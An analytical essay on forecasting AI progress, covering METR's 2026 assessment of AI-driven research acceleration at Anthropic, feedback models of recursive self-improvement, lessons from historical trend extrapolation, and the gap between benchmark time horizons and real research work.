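The cause that matters most for long-range forecasts is AI speeding up AI research, because it could strengthen itself. Anthropic has drawn a line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that line, and invited METR to examine the claim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

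METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

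The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this estimate, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, on top of whatever reasoning models had already added. The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, three of which the company finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. thezvi notes that with only the public models, a reader could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

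METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Drawing also on evidence beyond the index, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

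The judgement applies to well-specified tasks. AP reports METR's caution that the speed-up might be limited to work that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" tasks. Becker raises the same objection, and access to Anthropic's data does not remove it, because AECI consists of tasks that can be graded in this way.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) says the redactions include estimates of how much training had accelerated, how much progress came from each of compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this information to judge whether the speed-up can last.

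Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the causes of the speed-up commercially sensitive but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the data, even with full access to it.

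### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace of progress from 1 to about 1.7, compared with 1.9 from all causes together. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted a year.

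Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026) works backward from such a doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms and larger training runs both contribute to progress. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate.

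Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and experiment compute:

progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Tripling progress without extra compute then takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, but raises this to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else.

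In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The close match with Cotra's figure is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

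Summer estimates based on harder data were lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa calculated what eight times the code would mean for research. One version of the calculation, which assumes that AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, gave a researcher speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Kwa added that the true figure could be lower if AI writes wordier code, or code that nobody would otherwise have written. By the formula above, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 times raises the rate of algorithmic progress only 1.6-fold.

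The missing labor may not be needed if Anthropic also bought more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. His starting point is a similar formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

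The exponents sum to 1, so tripling both inputs triples progress, and researchers need to be only three times as productive instead of nine. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A rough calculation gives the same answer. If labor and compute grew by the same factor, labor supplied 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.4 times what it was before, instead of 1.7 times.

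This is consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can keep enlarging its final training runs at the old rate while spending much more on earlier experiments. But Tadepalli infers the increase from an incentive to spend more, and the public cannot see METR's figures on how Anthropic uses compute. How he divides the credit between AI and the extra chips is also debatable, since he says AI caused the company to buy them. For a forecast, it matters more that chips cost money and take time to make. Growth that depends on them will slow when spending does, even if AI systems continue to improve.

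Earlier in the year, Todd thought Anthropic's fast progress that spring was more likely a one-off gain than the result of a research feedback loop (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that Anthropic had built a much larger model sooner than expected and so brought later progress forward. Seven more months of fast growth make a one-off gain less convincing as the only explanation, as does METR's finding on training compute.

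### How feedback changes the curve

Whether a feedback loop produces superexponential growth depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms can express both. If A is the quality of the algorithms and R is the research effort,

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When people do all the research, R depends on hiring and on chips, and A can grow exponentially. If AI does the research, R rises with A. In the simplest case the two are proportional, and

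growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last and growth is superexponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, unless more staff and chips compensate.

The next table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. An AI system that can replace a research staff might be 10 or 20 doublings away, since nobody knows how capable it must be.

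| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Months to 10 doublings | Months to 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20% shorter | 18 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 10% shorter | 26 | 35 |
| 0 | the same | 40 | 80 |
| −0.07 | 5% longer | 50 | 132 |

With the end of 2026 as the starting point, the milestone could arrive any time from mid-2028 to the end of 2037. All four curves begin at the same speed, so even an accurate measurement of today's pace would not distinguish them. The arrival date depends heavily on the distance to the milestone when feedback is weak, but hardly at all when feedback is strong.

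The need to run experiments may weaken the loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether research labor and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling AI labor on the same chips raises software progress by 46%. If every idea needed a test of a fixed size, doubling labor would not raise progress at all once the chips were fully in use. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in the result.

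In September 2026, before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, if the loop has a fifth of the necessary strength, each advance leads to another a fifth as large, and the whole series adds up to 1.25 times the original advance. AI would make progress permanently faster by a quarter, but growth would remain exponential.

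By the same arithmetic, a pace of 1.7 times corresponds to a loop with about 40% of the strength needed for a runaway. That would put METR's result well above Naam's estimate but still short of a runaway. The calculation assumes that the loop's strength stays constant and that its effects have had time to build up. Lifland and colleagues dispute the first assumption. They think each additional ECI point has recently multiplied AI's speed-up of research by a larger factor than before, as might happen if AI were taking over more kinds of research task.

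### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has built this feedback into a model and revised its forecasts several times. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to take over coding. That December, the group updated its forecast to expect slower progress. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, giving a date of "around 2030", and reports a new forecast of 2034 for superintelligence.

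By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

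In August, Lifland and colleagues adopted the speed-up that AI gives software engineers as their preferred measure for forecasting. They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, estimate how fast the result is doubling, and extend the trend to the level they expect from an automated coder.

METR's report then led to the largest revision. The group now uses several lines of evidence to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a staff of the best human researchers working without AI.

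| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
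| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's index, its internal automation figures or its employees' reports, so an error in any of these could move several dates together.

The earliest date also comes from a model whose previous forecast had just failed. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues made the new forecast by keeping only the few simulated histories that matched METR's result. This is a reasonable way to update if the model's structure is right, but otherwise those histories may match November by accident and predict 2027 poorly. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this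 implied slower growth between May and November than the model usually produced. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why their earlier forecast had failed.

Some people who accept METR's findings still think the revision went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

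## How long trends last: the record of extrapolation

When nobody knows how long the causes of a trend will last, forecasters can ask how long other trends have lasted. People who expect AI progress to continue and people who expect it to flatten both cite examples that support their view.

### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected several trends that outlived predictions of their end, including the growth of solar power. The International Energy Agency kept projecting that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In 2009 the agency expected the world's solar capacity to reach 244 gigawatts by 2030, but capacity passed that level in 2016.

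The fall in birth rates is another example. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines were about to slow, but they continued at the old pace. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, and may only now have stopped falling. Alexander notes that birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still declining.

Moore's law is the best-known case. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and this slower rate is the one that lasted. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* credits the law with holding for more than 50 years, which is true only if halving the growth rate doesn't count as a break in the trend. Over 50 years, doubling every two years gives growth of about 34 million times,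 while doubling every year gives about a quadrillion.

The airspeed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling every 11 years on average, but nobody has beaten it since. At the old pace it would now be about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to leave Earth. Alexander describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. After the last generation, no government or company wanted to pay for another.

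These examples don't show how often trends last, because people selected them by outcome. Alexander's list covers forecasters who predicted a plateau too early and leaves out those who predicted one correctly. The birth-rate example covers only countries where the decline continued. Someone could compile an equally long list of trends that stopped.

### The population curve that reached infinity

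Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The divisor reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, which makes the predicted population infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve's shape by cooperation. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete for food, but people work together, so a larger population can develop better technology and grow even faster. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research have a similar feedback loop in mind.

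The population curve fitted the data well, with a typical error of 7%, and the date at which it reached infinity had a margin of error of only five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted that date to within 30 years from the population figures of his day. They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their data. That is true in calendar years, but the curve had doubled only about five times in nearly 2,000 years and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 68.

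| Start of year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast looked accurate for more than 30 years. In 1987 *Science* printed a reply titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, according to a list of replies kept by Umpleby, a systems scientist. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993, but according to a Canadian Mathematical Society conference abstract, population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994.

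The trend had broken long before that. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and was about 1.5% in 1993, when the curve implied 2.9%. Because population had first risen above the curve, it took decades of slowing growth to bring the two back together. Comparing only the totals would still have shown a close match a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

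Population stopped following the curve because birth rates fell. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended. This decline in births is itself a trend that has lasted longer than the UN forecast.

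### Testing many technologies at once

A fairer test covers every technology with usable data, whether or not its trend lasted. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It tests formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting them to early data and checking their predictions against later data, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves.

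Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas for predicting cost. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for airplanes in 1936. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

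The two laws performed almost equally well because production also grew exponentially in almost every case. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% every three years, whichever law is true. The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes, and the database had too few such cases to show which law was more accurate. A 2017 follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

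Plotting AI capabilities against release dates treats progress as a function of time, as Moore's law does. If progress depends on compute and research effort instead, it will slow when growth in those inputs slows. Older technologies offer little guidance on how much it would slow, because their production rarely stopped growing exponentially.

Nagy and colleagues concluded that technological progress can be forecast, within limits. Using data ending in 2009, they projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two in 2020 to a factor of about five in 2030.

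### Why errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a model called a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in yₜ, and nₜ is the random deviation from that average in year t, with standard deviation K.

In an ordinary straight-line fit, a surprise affects only one year, and the next point should fall near the line again. In a random walk, the surprise also shifts every later point. After an unusually good AI model appears, a straight-line forecast therefore stays near the old line, while a random-walk forecast starts from the new, higher level.

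A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead makes a typical error of

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future surprises. These partly cancel out, so on their own they make the error grow with the square root of time. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift, which only a longer record can reduce. This error builds up every year, so a forecaster who is off by 2% a year will be off by 20% after ten years on the logarithmic scale.

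The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years of past data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

A short record adds little error to next year's forecast, but it more than doubles the error of a forecast 20 years out. The forecaster also has to estimate the noise, K, and doing so from only five yearly changes doubles the mean squared error relative to the estimated noise.

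Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the data well. Trends did sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting failed. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that real progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

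Farmer and Lafond's sample was better selected than a list of anecdotes, but not perfectly. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs had doubled or tripled. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would fail that test, and the test could exclude a technology that improved for years and then got worse. Technologies that failed early probably never accumulated enough data to be included.

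Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic. K, their measure of this variability, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms. METR's time horizon, which doubles every seven months, grows by 1.19 a year on that scale, which would put K at about 0.92. With the six years of data METR had in 2025, their forecast-error formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.7 after one year, 4.5 after two and 16 after five. The predicted date for reaching a given time horizon would be off by about 10, 15 and 28 months respectively.

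These figures are only a rough guide, because none of the 53 technologies improved that fast and transistor cost is a different kind of quantity from task length. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of two at six months. The seven-month trend was about three times too low in the spring of 2026, roughly six months after the model it started from, so its error was larger than usual but not extraordinary.

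### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, a passer-by who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago can expect another eruption soon, but if the sign gives 100,000 years, there is almost no chance of seeing one within the hour.

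The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the process. The fraction of that life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the process has lasted T years, it will end within another s years only if that fraction is above T/(T + s), so

chance of ending within s years = s / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before the essay. The trend then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting another seven. Even on this default, it has only a 58% chance of lasting five more years, which is too low to justify a confident five-year extrapolation.

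The 22% chance of an end within two years depends on the assumed distribution. Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has, but in this formula seven years is the median remaining time, and the average is infinite because a few processes last extremely long. If the chance of surviving another s years is (T/(T + s))² instead, the average is seven years, and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. Both are Pareto distributions, the family Alexander assumes, and he says he does not know what such a distribution would mean for AI.

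The start date matters even more. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth in the time horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic came later. The next table applies the simple formula as of December 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of a change within 2 years | Chance of 5 more years |
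|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14.2 | 12% | 74% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7.8 | 20% | 61% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 | 48% | 31% |
| Speed-up at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1.2 | 63% | 19% |

The early dates apply to the claim that AI will keep improving, and the late ones to the claim that it will keep improving at the present rate. A change in the rate could also be an acceleration, as the last two in the table were. Lindy's law gives no reason to expect a slowdown rather than an acceleration.

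People also probably don't ask how long a trend will last at a random moment. They tend to ask once it has become alarming or impressive, and for a trend that uses up a limited resource, that may be near its end. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. The pattern was therefore about 260 years old in 1960, and Lindy's law would have given it a 12% chance of ending within 35 years. Von Foerster and the others counted from the time of Christ, which lowers the chance to less than 2%. The difference shows how much the start date can matter, though the case does not refute the rule, since it is famous because the pattern ended.

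People also know too much about AI to reason as if from complete ignorance. They know what data centers cost, how long they take to build and roughly when current rates of spending would become unaffordable. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these details expect scaling to continue at the current rate for "another few years", which is less than the seven years Lindy's law predicts. The forecasters are less sure whether AI could then speed up its own development. Lindy's law is a reasonable starting point for the parts nobody understands, such as how often researchers will find new methods, but it shouldn't override what people know about the rest.

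Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level of capability should either offer a model of data center growth and algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models go wrong, or accept Lindy's law. This demand is fair for someone who says "never", but it has less force against people who say only that the charts cannot settle the question. Anyone who predicts an early date should also offer a model.

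Marcus gives an example of a trend that does not last, and calls the mistake of extrapolating from it the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby's weight doubles in about four months. If it kept doubling at that rate, the child would weigh a trillion pounds soon after turning 12. He applies the comparison to METR's chart and to a forecast that Anthropic's revenue will reach $2 trillion in 2030.

Lindy's law would predict a baby's growth badly. It would give a four-month-old who has doubled in weight an even chance of keeping up that pace for another four months, but the second doubling actually takes about two years. We can predict babies' growth without Lindy's law because billions of them have already grown up, but we have no such record of completed AI booms. The comparison shows that early doubling does not guarantee more doubling, which Alexander already accepts, but it can't be used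 to predict when AI progress will slow.

Marcus names some possible causes of a slowdown: shortages of energy and chips, training aimed at benchmarks, and problems whose answers no program can check. He doesn't estimate when any of them would take effect. He did make one numerical prediction, that Claude Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work.

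### Scoring trend forecasts about AI

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had thought very fast progress plausible that year, perhaps with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the summer. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress was faster than before, but without the large jumps he had considered possible. By his figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term.

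He responded by lowering his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He also predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 7 hours by early May 2026, or to 11 hours starting from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. That month, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. No model had reached the eight-hour horizon expected in the summer of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached it the following February.

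Greenblatt had given a 25% chance that the 80% horizon would reach one month by the start of 2028, which would require it to double every 96 days. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

In a September 2025 post, Julian Schrittwieser made three dated predictions. The first was that models could work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. At a 50% success rate on METR's measure, Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about four months early. At 80%, Mythos Preview reached only about four hours, so the prediction failed by that standard.

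Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts by the end of 2027. These predictions are harder to score because the result depends on which work counts and who judges it. Anthropic's official forecast from March 2025 has the same problem. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt was skeptical of this forecast, but a time-horizon chart can't show who was right.

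Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 is much easier to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains why the forecast seemed too low by March, although METR had not yet measured any model at 24 hours. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

If the horizon was 16 hours in early May and doubled every 3.6 months, it passed 24 hours in July and will be about 70 hours at the end of the year. Cotra's first forecast, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, was too cautious, and her corrected guess in March of 100 hours or more may be too high.

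Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low in 2026. Thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial one. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The forecasts erred in both directions. OpenAI's 2018 compute trend and Greenblatt's early expectations for 2025 were too high, while most forecasts of time horizons for 2026 were too low, including the sigmoid that showed growth already slowing. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart have been far too high when judged by how AI performs on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The same burst of progress made all the low forecasts for 2026 wrong, so they are not independent mistakes. They resemble the runs of good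 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, which give little reason to expect an error in the same direction several years from now.

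## From benchmark trends to real work

A forecast based on METR's chart can be accurate for METR's tasks but not for ordinary work. METR's original study named five ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin cites them to criticize the study. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. No task involves working with or against anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same until the model changes it.

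Workplace tasks are also harder to separate from one another. Lee notes that goals can change during a project, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. A METR task might be to write a script that converts one file format into another. In an office, a programmer might instead hear that a customer finds the export confusing. The programmer would then have to ask the customer what is wrong, find out from a colleague why the format exists, and decide whether to change it.

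Tidy tasks are practical for METR because a program can score thousands of attempts cheaply and by the same standard. But developers can train models on any task that a program can score. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa concludes that results on such tasks will overstate real-world performance unless evaluators make the tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard.

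### How METR tested the gap

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of what they call messiness, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the situation changes while the model works. After allowing for task length, each additional sign lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. The tasks were fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 signs with none above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Still, success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks.

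METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers judged none of it ready to add to the project. The code often worked, but it had too few tests, poor formatting or low general quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a change that had passed the tests, so the model's work was still somewhat useful. The size of the drop from 38% to zero is uncertain because the study covered only one model and 18 tasks.

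A later METR note, listed in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), found the same problem on SWE-bench, where maintainers would reject many changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Human programmers can normally revise a rejected change, so one rejection doesn't mean the model couldn't have produced acceptable code.

The differences between fields are even larger. Kwa reports that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on such tasks.

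In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may not predict at all how hard it is for a model. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Data from inside AI companies covers work that researchers wanted done anyway. For a September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether its researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would take. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In November it extended the series and revised the method. In the new figures, the share of tasks that agents completed on their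 own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for those estimated at two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated at four to eight hours.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad categories and others cover single tasks.

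| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The average therefore depends on what researchers ask for. If half the requests were for monitoring training runs and half for code to serve models, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to four-fifths of the requests, the same agents would succeed 68% of the time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The average could also understate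 the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work as agents improve.

METR's formula converts OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below uses the logarithmic midpoint of each task group's time range, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× | 5 months |
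| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× | 19 months |

Both rows describe the same agents over the same seven months. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, so the fitted curve became shallower and the point where it reaches 80% hardly moved. The 80% figures are very fragile because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter than either. Still, the table shows that a claim about how fast AI is improving at real work can depend heavily on the success rate chosen.

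Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows a level and not a growth rate. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at Google at about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which includes an upward adjustment.

Agents can be useful even if they can complete only short tasks unassisted. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal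 model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

The difference between assisted and unassisted work also explains an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's statements. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it reported that agents failed at 65% of tasks lasting half a day to a day. The September definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, while the November figure covers whatever researchers asked for and counts a task as a success only if the agents finished it alone.

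### Naam's comparison

Naam compares these figures with what benchmarks imply. No one had measured the current models' 80% horizons on METR's older tasks, so he estimated them from capability scores, using the rule that about five ECI points double the horizon. His estimate is 33 times the 80% horizon at OpenAI, which works out to about 9 hours instead of 16 minutes, and 41 times the one at Google, or about 6 hours instead of 9 minutes. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

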